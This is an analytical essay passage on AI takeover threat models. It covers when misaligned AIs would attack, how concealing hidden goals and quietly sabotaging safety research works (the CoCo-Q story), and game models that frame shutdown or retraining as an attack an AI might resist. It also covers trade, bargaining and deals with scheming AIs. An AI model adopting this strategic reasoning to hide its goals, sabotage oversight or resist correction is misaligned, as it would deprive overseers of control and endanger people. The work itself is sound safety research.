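Agents may also misjudge their chances. In a simulation by titotal, a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how long they need to prepare for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years, and their estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Each AI attacks once its estimated preparation time has passed. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, because it comes from the most overconfident AI. With only ten AIs, it most often comes after about 7.5 years. Even with three, the first attack is premature seven times in eight, because avoiding that would require all three to overestimate the time they need.

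In a second simulation, titotal releases the AIs over five years, and later ones need less preparation and make better estimates. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years too early. He thinks such failures would alert people to the danger, and might also provoke other AIs to attack before security improved.

These results depend on the AIs making independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake, and then the number of copies would hardly matter. An AI that knew its estimates were unreliable could also wait longer. titotal replies that there is no reason to expect every AI to be so cautious, and that an AI might accept a one-in-a-million chance if it valued success highly enough.

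Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagree about how rational these early systems would be. One expects some to break out too soon and others to wait too long. Another expects any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to behave quite rationally. The first commenter replies that an AI could be good at understanding the world but bad at reasoning about its own values and future selves, because training may not have selected for the second skill. This seems plausible, and such a weakness would affect the decision to wait more than most decisions, since the value of waiting depends on what the agent's future self will want.

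### Waiting for a colder universe

The most extreme proposal about waiting is in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), which suggests that we may see no sign of alien civilisations because some are "aestivating", or sleeping through a hot season. The paper starts from the premise that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. It concludes that an advanced civilisation might expand to secure raw materials and then do almost nothing for hundreds of billions of years or more.

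Their reason is that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to temperature. As the universe cools, the same store of energy could eventually support up to $10^{30}$ times as much computation. The wait would end after about 1.4 trillion years, when the background temperature stops falling, or perhaps after about 270 billion years, when quantum effects become the main limit on correcting errors. Without a limit like these, the civilisation would face what Sandberg and colleagues call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", never using its resources because waiting longer would always be better.

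Even a gain this large makes waiting worthwhile only if the risk is very small. Spread over 1.4 trillion years, the gain amounts to growth of about 5 billionths of a percent per year. If the civilisation faced a constant annual risk of losing everything, and that risk exceeded about 1 in 20 billion, it would do better to use its resources immediately. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to have reduced such risks to a minimum. They also suggest that a civilisation could pause its experience, so that the wait would seem instantaneous.

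Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical argument for delay. They say it assumes that a civilisation must release the disorder from its computations into the background radiation. The universe still contains huge amounts of matter out of equilibrium, such as hot bodies near cold ones, which could absorb the disorder instead. The amount of computation this matter allows doesn't depend on the background temperature, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

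According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilisation would have a reason to wait only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up any differences within it that could provide useful work. Until then, the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to take control of more. For example, a civilisation could trap some of today's background radiation in an insulated container and draw work from it later, when the surroundings were colder.

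## Which means an agent would choose: seizure, concealment, trade or cooperation

An agent that knows when to act still has to decide how. In the timing model, it could only attempt a takeover or keep waiting. In practice, an agent that wants more resources or a longer life can often get some of what it wants by agreement, and the instrumental convergence thesis gives no reason to expect one method over another.

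### Four means

Seizure means taking control of something without the consent of whoever holds it. It includes theft, hacking and war. Trade is an exchange in which each side gives up something for something it values more. In cooperation, the parties work towards an outcome that all of them want. Concealment means keeping others from finding out what the agent wants, can do or has done.

Suppose Anna needs money to repair her car. She could take it from the till at work, sell her bicycle, or split the bill with a neighbour who needs a lift to town every morning. Selling the bicycle is a trade, because the buyer doesn't have to care whether Anna's car runs again. Splitting the bill is cooperation, because the neighbour also wants the car to run, though for his own reasons. Cooperation differs from trade in requiring at least one shared aim, even if that aim is only a step towards different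 ends. Writers on AI often use "cooperation" more loosely, for any behaviour that people would accept, including obedience.

Concealment can accompany seizure, trade or cooperation. Anna would hide the theft, but she might also hide from the buyer how badly she needs the money, or from the neighbour that she plans to move away next month. So we can't infer from an agent's concealment whether it is stealing, trading or cooperating.

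### Seizure in a model of regions and resources

Some writers have argued that a powerful AI would leave people alone because the universe has plenty of resources, or would treat them well because trade and cooperation are useful for nearly any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model to test these claims in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources, such as energy or a particular technology, and some actions produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the regions:

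$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. It then has no reason to protect people who live there or to harm them as an end in itself. But it may be able to use the region's resources somewhere it does care about.

The main theorem concerns what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for using a region that produces new resources and may tie up some of the agent's existing ones but never loses any. If a cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without the region's resources, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

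This can hold even if the agent cares what happens in the region. Suppose the best it can achieve elsewhere is worth 50 without the region's resources and 60 with them. It will extract resources as long as the difference between the best and worst possible states of the region is worth less than 10 to it.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1 in the regions it cares about. It can permanently destroy a bit by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and the other regions together contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, it burns every bit in the region, or all but one. If it cares about the region, it turns 0s into 1s or burns them until at most one 0 remains.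 In both cases, people who liked the original pattern would lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that an agent seizes resources when it acts to increase its own pool of them. By that definition, a farmer seizes sunlight, and a merchant seizes the goods he buys, even from willing sellers. The theorem shows that the agent will get something out of the region, but not that it will do so against the wishes of the people there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the agent would trade with these people, but only as long as it gained more by trading than by taking.

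Force looks attractive in the model largely because of how the model treats losses and risk. A cheap lunch has to return everything the agent put in, so an invasion that destroyed some of the agent's machines wouldn't qualify, however much it captured. The agent also knows exactly what each of its actions will lead to, so it never risks defeat. The people in one region can't damage what the agent has built in another. These assumptions may suit an agent far stronger than anyone who might resist it, but for a weaker agent they leave out most of the reasons not to fight.

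Benson-Tilsen and Soares do informally discuss the resources an agent would spend to seize others. They say that anyone who expects an AI to leave humanity alone has to argue that stripping the Earth would use up more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight per day, and plants and other biomass hold about 100 million more. There is far more energy in space, but that gives the agent no reason to spare the Earth, since it could take both.

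The rule built from Carlsmith's factors extends the comparison to agents of any strength. Let $p$ be the probability that seizure succeeds, $W$ what it then brings, $c$ the cost of fighting, win or lose, and $T$ the value of the best available agreement. An agent with no inhibition about force should choose seizure when

$$pW - c > T$$

Benson-Tilsen and Soares in effect assume that $p$ is 1 and $c$ is 0. The agent then takes whatever it can unless an agreement is worth at least as much as everything it could capture.

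### Getting rich within the law

One argument for trade is that $T$ could be large. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to campaign for legal rights rather than overthrow our institutions. An AI with legal personhood could get a job, earn property and spend it on whatever it wanted, including paperclips. He thinks such AIs might even leave people better off, because an economy benefits from scale and specialisation.

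His argument can hold even if takeover is easy. As AIs become more capable, takeover gets easier, but so does getting rich, so the extra benefit of takeover may shrink. Suppose an AI could lawfully obtain 95% of what it would control after a takeover, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. The attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 95%. If the AI could lawfully obtain only 20%, any chance above 20% would be enough.

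A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* says that many social scientists think war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade between rational parties who are well informed and can negotiate.

Barnett also points out that almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. This is a fair reply to the claim that different goals are enough to cause violence. But most people have consciences, and nearly all of them live under governments much stronger than they are. An AI might have no conscience and might become stronger than any government, so peace among humans is only weak evidence about what it would do.

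Lawful gain can still cause harm. An AI company could lobby for permission to release huge amounts of waste heat, then make a region unliveable without breaking any law. People might object to this as strongly as they would to an invasion.

The lawful route also has to exist. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under existing law it doesn't. An AI is its developer's property, so it can't own anything or enforce a contract, and the developer may retrain or delete it at will. If the AI resisted, police and courts would take the developer's side. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game in which people and the AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by people.

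| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace.

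Giving AIs a right not to be shut down might avoid this conflict. Suppose people still control the AI but guarantee it benefits worth 1,500, which leaves them 3,500 of the 5,000 that control is worth. The AI now gets more by obeying than by fighting, and people get more than they would by leaving it alone. But this solution depends heavily on the payoffs. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer control, so no division works if controlling an AI that doesn't resist is worth only 3,999. An AI might also expect people to withdraw the right as soon as it became burdensome.

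Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But an AI and a hospital could make an enforceable contract to exchange a new cancer treatment for computing power, and both would gain from that exchange and each later one.

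Trade gives patient agents more reason to keep the peace. Suppose that peace also lets each side gain 300 a year from trade, starting immediately. An AI that attacks a peaceful partner gains 2,000 at once but loses all the trade. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the trade is worth 3,000, so the AI should keep trading. With a discount factor of 0.8, the trade is worth only 1,500, so the AI should attack.

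In this example, even a patient AI should attack if it expects people to attack, because it would lose the trade anyway and 1,000 is better than nothing. Trade makes peace a stable outcome, but each side must still believe the other will choose it. Salib and Goldstein are more confident, because they expect the gains from trade to become enormous over time. They also point out that property gives an AI something to lose. A fine can't deter an AI that owns nothing and already expects its developer to delete it.

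### Bargaining over what already exists

Selling a cancer treatment creates something new for both sides. But an AI and humanity might also want the same land, energy or computers, so that one side's gain would be the other's loss. Even then, they would usually have a reason to avoid a fight. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in a 1995 model of war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies that model to AI systems with roughly human-level power.

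Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI has a 0.3 chance of winning everything, and each side loses 0.1 in the fighting whatever the outcome. Fighting is therefore worth $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ to the AI and $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$ to people. The AI should accept any share above 0.2, and people should accept any division that leaves them more than 0.6. Any share $x$ for the AI between 0.2 and 0.4 suits both. In general, with $c_A$ as the AI's cost of fighting and $c_H$ as the human cost, the range is

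$$p - c_A \leq x \leq p + c_H$$

The range of bargains that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as the total value that fighting would use up or destroy. As long as that total is above zero, some such bargain exists.

The bargain still reflects what each side could do by force. An AI with a 0.6 chance of winning could get between 0.5 and 0.7 of the resources without fighting. An AI that acquires resources peacefully may therefore still be able and willing to seize them, and may be receiving them because everyone knows it could fight for them.

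One explanation for why wars happen even though a suitable bargain exists is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks its chance of winning is 0.6, it will demand at least 0.5. If people think the AI's chance is 0.3, they will offer at most 0.4, and the negotiations will fail. With these costs, there is no deal whenever the AI's estimate of its chance is more than 0.2 higher than the human estimate.

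Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AIs. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Some people may also find it hard to imagine AIs as anything but obedient tools, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody knows how strong the AI is.

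A bargain can also fail when both sides agree on all the facts. Suppose they both know that the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.8 in a few years. Fighting will then be worth 0.7 to the AI, so it will demand at least that much, whatever it agreed to earlier. That leaves people with at most 0.3, but they can expect 0.6 if they fight now.

The AI could try to make up for this by taking less today, but even taking nothing may not be enough. Suppose the resources yield a steady income, and the cost of fighting is proportional to the income at stake. If the AI took nothing until the change in power, people would still do better to fight now whenever the period after the change was more than a third longer than the period before it.

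Both sides would prefer a permanent division that gave the AI 0.3 to fighting now. The AI would get more than the 0.2 it can expect from fighting, and people would keep 0.7 rather than 0.6. But both sides know that the AI will have a reason to break this agreement when it becomes stronger. Without some way to bind the AI's later choices, people have a reason to attack first, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack before they do.

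A smaller increase in power would not have this effect. If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 0.45, it would later demand at least 0.35, and people could still keep up to 0.65, so they would have no reason to fight now. In this example, people have a reason to attack only if they expect the AI's chance to rise above 0.5, an increase larger than the total cost of fighting. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power changes gradually. He therefore worries most about sudden jumps in AI capabilities and proposes capping their growth.

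Some concessions that an AI and its developers might negotiate would change the balance of power between them. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, and letting it improve itself would weaken people. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever gets the territory gains a military advantage. Compromise is hard because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power to the AI. Survival and self-improvement, two of the standard convergent subgoals, are therefore unusually difficult to pursue by trade.

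Ongoing trade could sometimes replace a binding promise. Suppose the AI has agreed to a share of 0.4 and later becomes strong enough that fighting would be worth 0.7. If peaceful trade brings it at least another 0.3, which it would lose in a war, it gains nothing by breaking the agreement. Whether it keeps the agreement would then depend more on the size of these gains than on whether it was sincere when it made the promise.

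### Would a much stronger agent trade?

This solution requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to AIs of "moderate" power, whose abilities are roughly human, with a wide margin on either side. A weaker AI can't resist its developers, while a much stronger one might need nothing from people and run no risk in overpowering them. Goldstein says that models of war don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting.

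If an AI approaching that position has a 99% chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of only 0.1% of the resources by fighting, Fearon's formula implies that it will demand at least 98.9% of them. A bargain is still possible, but people can keep no more than about 1%.

Salib and Goldstein reply that even a far more capable AI might find human labour worth buying. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either 100 units of research or 10 units of cleaning, while a person can do 1 unit of either. The AI gives up 10 units of research for each unit of cleaning it does, while the person gives up only 1. If the AI gives the person 5 units of research in exchange for each unit of cleaning, both are better off.

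The AI therefore does better to hire the person than to do the cleaning itself. But it could also take the land and energy that keep the person alive and use them to run a machine. If that machine could do 20 units of cleaning an hour, the person's labour would no longer be a reason to leave them those resources. Comparative advantage explains why the AI would want to trade with people who keep their property, but whether it would let them keep that property depends, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, on how many resources it would use up in taking it.

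Trade is therefore an agent's best choice when others have something it can't take or replace more easily, and when it expects them to keep their side of the deal. An agent strong enough to seize what it wants with almost no effort or loss seems to have no need to trade. That is much less plausible for the AIs that come before it, which could still lose a fight, or could win one only by wrecking the factories and power stations they wanted.

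### What good behaviour reveals about a hidden goal

An agent that intends to seize something later has a reason to look like an honest trading partner now. If an AI does a developer's task well, it may be cooperating because it wants what the developer wants, or it may be hiding different goals because it expects people to notice bad behaviour and respond, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

A good result is evidence that an AI is cooperative only to the extent that a hiding AI would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose people start out thinking an AI is equally likely to be cooperative or hiding. If a hiding AI never gives itself away, they should still think so after a million good results. If it gives itself away on 1% of tasks, 100 good results should lower their estimate of the chance that it is hiding from 50% to about 27%, and 500 should lower it to less than 1%. The number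 of good results matters much less than how often a hiding AI would give itself away, and people may have no reliable way to estimate that.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* illustrates the problem with a story set in 2028. An AI called CoCo-Q wants to control the future but knows it has no reasonable chance of doing so. It therefore mostly does what people ask, quietly sabotages safety research a little, and never attempts a takeover. Its developers don't discover what it wants, and they deploy a more capable successor that is also misaligned, which eventually leads to a takeover.

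CoCo-Q's concealment harms its developers and does little to benefit CoCo-Q. A hiding agent must spend most of its time serving other people's goals. It also can't ask for what it wants, because a request would reveal its goal. If it hides its strength as well, people will underestimate its chance of winning a conflict and offer it too little in any negotiation. It may still expose itself by mistake.

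Concealment is worth these drawbacks if the agent expects to be in a much better position later, and expects people to take that position away if they learn the truth. CoCo-Q meets the second condition but not the first. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses "early" for misaligned AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control over the future. Such an AI will probably be obsolete before it could gain such control.

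The early AI might hope that a successor will succeed where it can't, but as in Carlsmith's example of the yearly models, this helps only if the successor shares its goals or rewards it. If the early AI tried to shape the successor's goals, it would be attempting a task its own developers failed at, even though they worked openly and had more resources. Nor can a successor promise a reward before it exists, whereas people already exist and can negotiate.

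### Why an AI might declare its goals

In the deal Redwood Research describes, the developer sets money aside in a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI reveals that it is misaligned, stops sabotaging its work and helps make later systems safe. This is trade rather than cooperation because the AI only has to care about the payment, not about whether people are safe.

Suppose an AI values a payment in proportion to its size and gets nothing if people break their promise. It should accept an offer instead of attempting a takeover when the value of the offer, multiplied by the probability that people will keep their word, exceeds the value of a successful takeover multiplied by the probability of success. The three agents from the timing model would therefore require very different offers, which the table gives as shares of what a successful takeover would be worth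 to each agent.

| Agent | Overall chance of takeover | Minimum offer if it trusts people 50% | Minimum offer if it trusts people 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 72% | None is large enough | About 80% |
| Exposed | 25% | 50% | 28% |
| Short-lived | 8% | 16% | 9% |

An early AI with a 1% chance of taking over would accept a 2% share of what it could win, even if it thought people had only a 50% chance of keeping their word. Frequent retraining and replacement give a short-lived agent a reason to attempt a takeover early, but they also make it willing to settle for less. They could therefore lead to an early attack or an early confession, depending partly on whether anyone has made a credible offer.

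An AI that wanted only modest resources would accept much less than these figures suggest. But some AIs might want things people would find abhorrent, and no amount of money would make a deal with them acceptable.

Redwood Research thinks the main obstacles to a deal are the ones Fearon identified as causes of war. Each side has private information that it could give away by negotiating. The AI can't offer to reveal that it is misaligned without partly revealing it, and once people know, they could retrain it. People will remember the conversation, and by default the AI won't. Fearon also lists goods that neither side is willing to divide, but Redwood Research expects this problem to be rare.

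The hardest problem is again commitment. The AI can't take its developer to court, so it has to rely on the foundation's trustees and on people's record of keeping promises. Paying promptly for improvements that people can check immediately would help build that record, while deliberately teaching AIs false information would damage it. A larger offer can make up for some distrust, but an implausibly generous one might look like a trick.

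People have to trust the AI too. They might not be able to tell for years whether it stopped its sabotage, so Redwood Research suggests withholding most of the payment until they have better tools to check. Delayed payment wouldn't appeal to an AI that cared mainly about the near future, but it would give a patient AI a reason to help people stay in control, because it gets paid only if they do.

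A confession can be as ambiguous as good behaviour, because a model that was never hiding anything might claim to be misaligned once AIs learn that developers pay for confessions. Redwood Research would probably make payment depend on evidence that the AI was actually scheming and able to help.

The post *Can the AI afford to wait?* doesn't predict what an AI would do if it wanted power but could neither succeed now nor safely wait. The AI might negotiate, or it might keep quiet because it saw nothing to gain by speaking. One commenter adds that speaking might also help because the AI's published arguments for its goal could keep influencing people after its developers had deleted it, whether or not anyone kept a promise.

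### Cooperation until the agent can leave

The deal with CoCo-Q requires no common aim, but Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, describes a case in which people and an AI would share one for a while. He argues that most discussion of AI takeover assumes an AI must control the Earth to be secure. Instead, it could work with people to build an industry in space, perhaps on Mars, that machines would eventually run by themselves.

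Machines don't need air or mild weather, so they could operate where people wouldn't want to live. At first, the space industry would depend on Earth for precision parts and specialised tools. Later, it would make more of these itself, until people could no longer stop it by cutting off supplies or switching off a data centre. Potapov thinks the project might take several decades to a century. In the meantime, a war on Earth would interrupt the deliveries the AI needed most.

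Potapov presents this as an addition to Saklakov's model of an AI that can either cooperate or take control. He makes no calculation, but Saklakov's main example allows one. In that example, the AI faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. Suppose this risk disappears after a certain number of steps because the AI has become independent.

| Steps until independence | Value of cooperating, in steps' reward | Takes control if the cost is below |
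|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 49 |
| 100 | 57 | 42 |
| 50 | 68 | 31 |
| 20 | 84 | 15 |

The prospect of independence makes cooperation more attractive, as Potapov expects. An AI that would lose 35 steps' reward by taking control would cooperate if it could become independent in 50 steps, but not if it had no prospect of independence. But the effect is small when independence is far off. If a step lasts a year, Potapov's longest estimate lowers the loss needed to make the AI cooperate only from 49 steps' reward to 42. His argument then depends mostly on the claim that an AI that still needed the Earth's factories would lose a great deal by fighting.

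The calculation also assumes that an independent AI would have no further reason to fight. This is true in Saklakov's model, because the AI's only gain from fighting is removing the risk of shutdown. A real AI might also want the Earth's resources. Potapov expects these to matter less once the AI can reach the much larger supply in space, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares's reply applies here too. An agent that wants as much as possible has a reason to take both, unless it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth.

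Some goals wouldn't fit the plan. An AI that wanted to change how human societies work couldn't do so by moving to Mars, and one that cared only about the next ten years wouldn't wait for a project that might take fifty. Cooperation suits an agent that can use resources almost anywhere, is patient, and needs help that people wouldn't give under threat.

People would also have to agree, and an independent base in space is the kind of change in power that undermines bargains in Fearon's model. If they thought it would raise the AI's chance of winning a conflict from 0.3 to 0.8, they would have a reason to stop the project while they still could. Potapov acknowledges that people may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to prove that it won't turn on them later. He suggests that the early years would at least give people more time to supervise the AI and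 improve its goals, with its access to supplies from Earth conditional on its cooperation. That would help only if they did so before the AI stopped needing the supplies.

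## How far an agent would go

An AI that no longer needed supplies from Earth might still leave people alone. It might already have as much as it wanted, or think taking more was too risky.

How much an agent wants is separate from how much it will risk or give up to get it, and we can't infer from either how much harm it will do. Suppose Anna needs $500 to repair her car. She might steal the money only if nobody could catch her, or she might steal it in front of a policeman. She might take it from a supermarket that would never notice the loss, or from a neighbour who then couldn't buy insulin.

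The same is true at a much larger scale. The Earth makes up about three millionths of the mass of the Solar System, so an agent that would be content with ten millionths of the system's matter could use up the whole Earth and still want more. Another agent might want every atom in the galaxy but never attack anyone who could fight back, because it refuses to run even a slight risk of destruction.

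### When the pursuit of power becomes catastrophic

The strongest claim Thorstad distinguishes, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that there are several things that many intelligent agents would probably pursue so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The weaker claim, Goal Pursuit, is only that they would probably pursue these things to some extent.

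Thorstad points out that most people pursue money, but almost nobody tries to gain permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because we would expect to fail, but also because most people find ruling the world unappealing. The example shows that an agent can seek power all its life without seeking a catastrophic amount, though it doesn't show that AIs would be similar.

An agent content with a tiny fraction of the Solar System would still fit Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if it took that fraction from the Earth. Someone defending the claim could therefore argue that AIs will want vast resources, or that even an AI that wanted a modest amount would be disastrous if that amount belonged to people.

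The usual argument for the claim is that developers will probably build misaligned AIs, and that misaligned AIs would pursue power this far. Thorstad replies that the term "misaligned" is too broad. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone to promote it. He suggests two more severe kinds of misalignment that might support the argument. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI regards some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the badness of disempowering people.

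To see how underweighting a loss differs from swamping it, suppose an AI should count human disempowerment as a loss of 1 million units of utility. An AI that counts it as a loss of 1 unit is underweighting it. Another AI might count the full million, but if both AIs gain 1 unit from every paperclip, more than a million paperclips would swamp the loss. If the value of paperclips levelled off at 500 units for both AIs, paperclips could never swamp the loss for the AI that counts the full million, but the AI that underweights disempowerment would still accept it for two paperclips.

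Thorstad doubts that developers will deploy AIs with misalignment this severe. He accepts that training can go wrong in smaller ways. One program, rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he argues that no known example is nearly as severe as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. He adds that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake.

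The last point is weaker than the others, because being able to explain a mistake is different from being motivated to avoid it. His claim about severity can also be disputed. If an AI's utility rises linearly with the number of paperclips, even a very slight interest in them may be enough to cause a catastrophe. At a millionth of a unit each, a little over a trillion paperclips would outweigh the loss of all million units from its other goals, and a trillion is a small number for an AI that could use the resources of a solar system. Whether a small error in an AI's values can have catastrophic results therefore depends on whether the value of its other goals levels off.

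### The shape of the utility function

A choice between a safe share and a gamble shows how much this matters. The example is a new illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an agent can keep 1% of all resources for certain, or make a bid that has a probability $p$ of gaining everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Let $u(x)$ be the utility it gets from a share $x$ of all resources, with $u(0)=0$. If it has no inhibitions, it should gamble when

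$$p > \frac{u(0.01)}{u(1)}$$

For an agent whose utility is $x$, the right-hand side is 0.01, so it gambles whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If its utility is the square root of $x$, 1% of the resources already gives it a tenth of the maximum utility, so it gambles only if its chance of success is above 10%.

A satiable goal is one that modest resources satisfy almost completely. For example, an agent with utility function $u(x) = 1 - e^{-x/0.001}$ gets 63% of the maximum utility from 0.1% of all resources and 99.995% from 1%. It gambles only if its chance of success is above about 0.99995.

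The table includes a second satiable agent, whose utility levels off more slowly, and shows what happens if the agents start with only 0.01% of all resources. The last column replaces the gamble with a choice in which taking resources carries no risk but requires effort in proportion to the amount taken. The effort of taking everything would subtract 0.001 units of utility, and owning everything is worth about 1 unit to each agent.

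| Agent | Utility of share $x$ | Gambles a sure 1% if $p$ is above | Gambles a sure 0.01% if $p$ is above | Share it takes if taking is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Everything |
| Square-root | $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.10 | 0.01 | Everything |
| Slowly satiable | $x/(x+0.001)$ | 0.91 | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| Quickly satiable | $1-e^{-x/0.001}$ | 0.99995 | 0.095 | 1.4% |

At a 50% chance of success, the linear and square-root agents would risk a 1% share to gain everything, but the satiable agents would not.

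A satiable agent is cautious only while it has something to lose. With 0.01% of all resources, either satiable agent would gamble on a 10% chance of success, and with nothing, it would gamble on any chance. In terms of Carlsmith's five factors, the shape of the curve determines how much better a takeover looks to the agent than the best benign alternative, but people partly control that alternative.

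The two satiable agents behave almost identically when they are poor, but very differently when resources are safe to take. The slowly satiable agent takes nearly everything, because even the last resources add slightly more to its utility than the effort of taking them subtracts. The quickly satiable agent stops at 1.4%, because the benefit of further resources shrinks so fast. Even if the effort were a thousand times smaller, it would take only about 2.1%. Knowing that an agent's goal is "modest" is therefore not enough to predict how much it will take when resources require little effort. That amount depends on the far end of its utility curve, where the agent is already almost completely satisfied and its behaviour would give an observer very little evidence of the curve's shape.

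If an agent's utility is the logarithm of its share, it always prefers more, but having nothing is infinitely bad. It would take everything if that were safe, but it would refuse any gamble that could leave it with nothing, however likely success was.

### The agent that keeps checking its paperclip

Some writers argue that even modest goals lead to unlimited acquisition. The best-known example is the agent in Bostrom's 2012 paper that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. The number is ten in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of his 2014 book, and one in the version Carlsmith discusses. In the book, Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure at people's expense.

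The argument depends on the agent scoring its plans by expected utility. It gets the same utility from one paperclip as from a billion, but it can't be certain that the one it made exists and meets the specification, so its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. The agent could raise that probability slightly by inspecting the paperclip again and correcting any fault it finds, or by making a spare. More computers and raw materials would allow more inspections and spares.

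One of this argument's three premises is that the agent has no other motives that would compete with checking, unlike Carlsmith's person, who would rather stay home with their family.

Another premise is that some doubt always remains and that more resources can reduce it. The doubt is plausible, since any agent could be mistaken about its memories or senses. But a check raises expected utility only if the agent could do something about a bad result. If the goal was to have a paperclip on the desk by noon, checking at one o'clock is pointless. Gallow's milk-delivery agent is less reassuring, because after the delivery it could still gather resources to make sure the milk had arrived. Goals with a deadline avoid this problem, as long as the agent can't do much damage before the deadline.

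The remaining premise is that acquiring more resources takes almost no effort. Bostrom defends it for a superintelligence with advanced technology and no rivals. Such an AI could use more resources to think faster, run for longer, make backups and strengthen its defences. He therefore calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that, because people often accumulate wealth to gain status or friends, an AI without a social life would be content with enough computing power to run its own mind. Even if the AI cared only about its home planet, it could collect resources from the rest of the cosmos to work out better ways of using that planet and to protect it. Self-copying probes would let it do this with little effort.

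He also considers an agent that discounts the future. Such an agent can still have reason to expand. Resources that arrive in a hundred million years are worth almost nothing to it today, but it discounts the resources it would spend on sending a probe at that time by the same factor. If the probe would be worth sending then, it is worth planning for now.

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* objects that a 1% risk of losing the paperclip would make takeover less appealing. The objection still works when the risk is far smaller. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt but has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently ruining the paperclip. The agent should stop after four checks, because a fifth would add more risk than the doubt it removed. If the risk per check were one in a trillion, it should stop after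 ten.

Making the risk a million times smaller therefore adds only six checks. Checking continues forever only if it takes no resources and carries no risk, or if the resources and risk involved shrink at least as fast as the agent's doubt. Bostrom's probes might come close to meeting this condition in empty space, where nobody would resist them. They would be much less likely to on Earth, where people might find out what the agent was doing and stop it.

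This limits how many times the agent checks, but not how much harm it does. If the fourth check required a computer the size of a city, the agent might displace many people before it stopped. The paperclip argument seems to show that an agent with a limited goal may still acquire resources without limit, but not that such agents usually do.

### Satisficing and quantilization

The paperclip agent keeps checking because it is a maximiser, which means it prefers any increase in expected utility, however small. Designers could instead try to build a satisficer, which accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. If that level were a 99% chance of one paperclip, the agent could make one, look at it and stop.

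A satisficer, an agent that accepts any result meeting a set standard, could conquer the world, because that would meet the standard. Satisficing sets a minimum for results but no maximum for resources or effort, so predicting what a satisficer will do requires knowing how it chooses among the actions that are good enough. It might build a maximiser to do its work, since a maximiser would be very likely to reach the required level.

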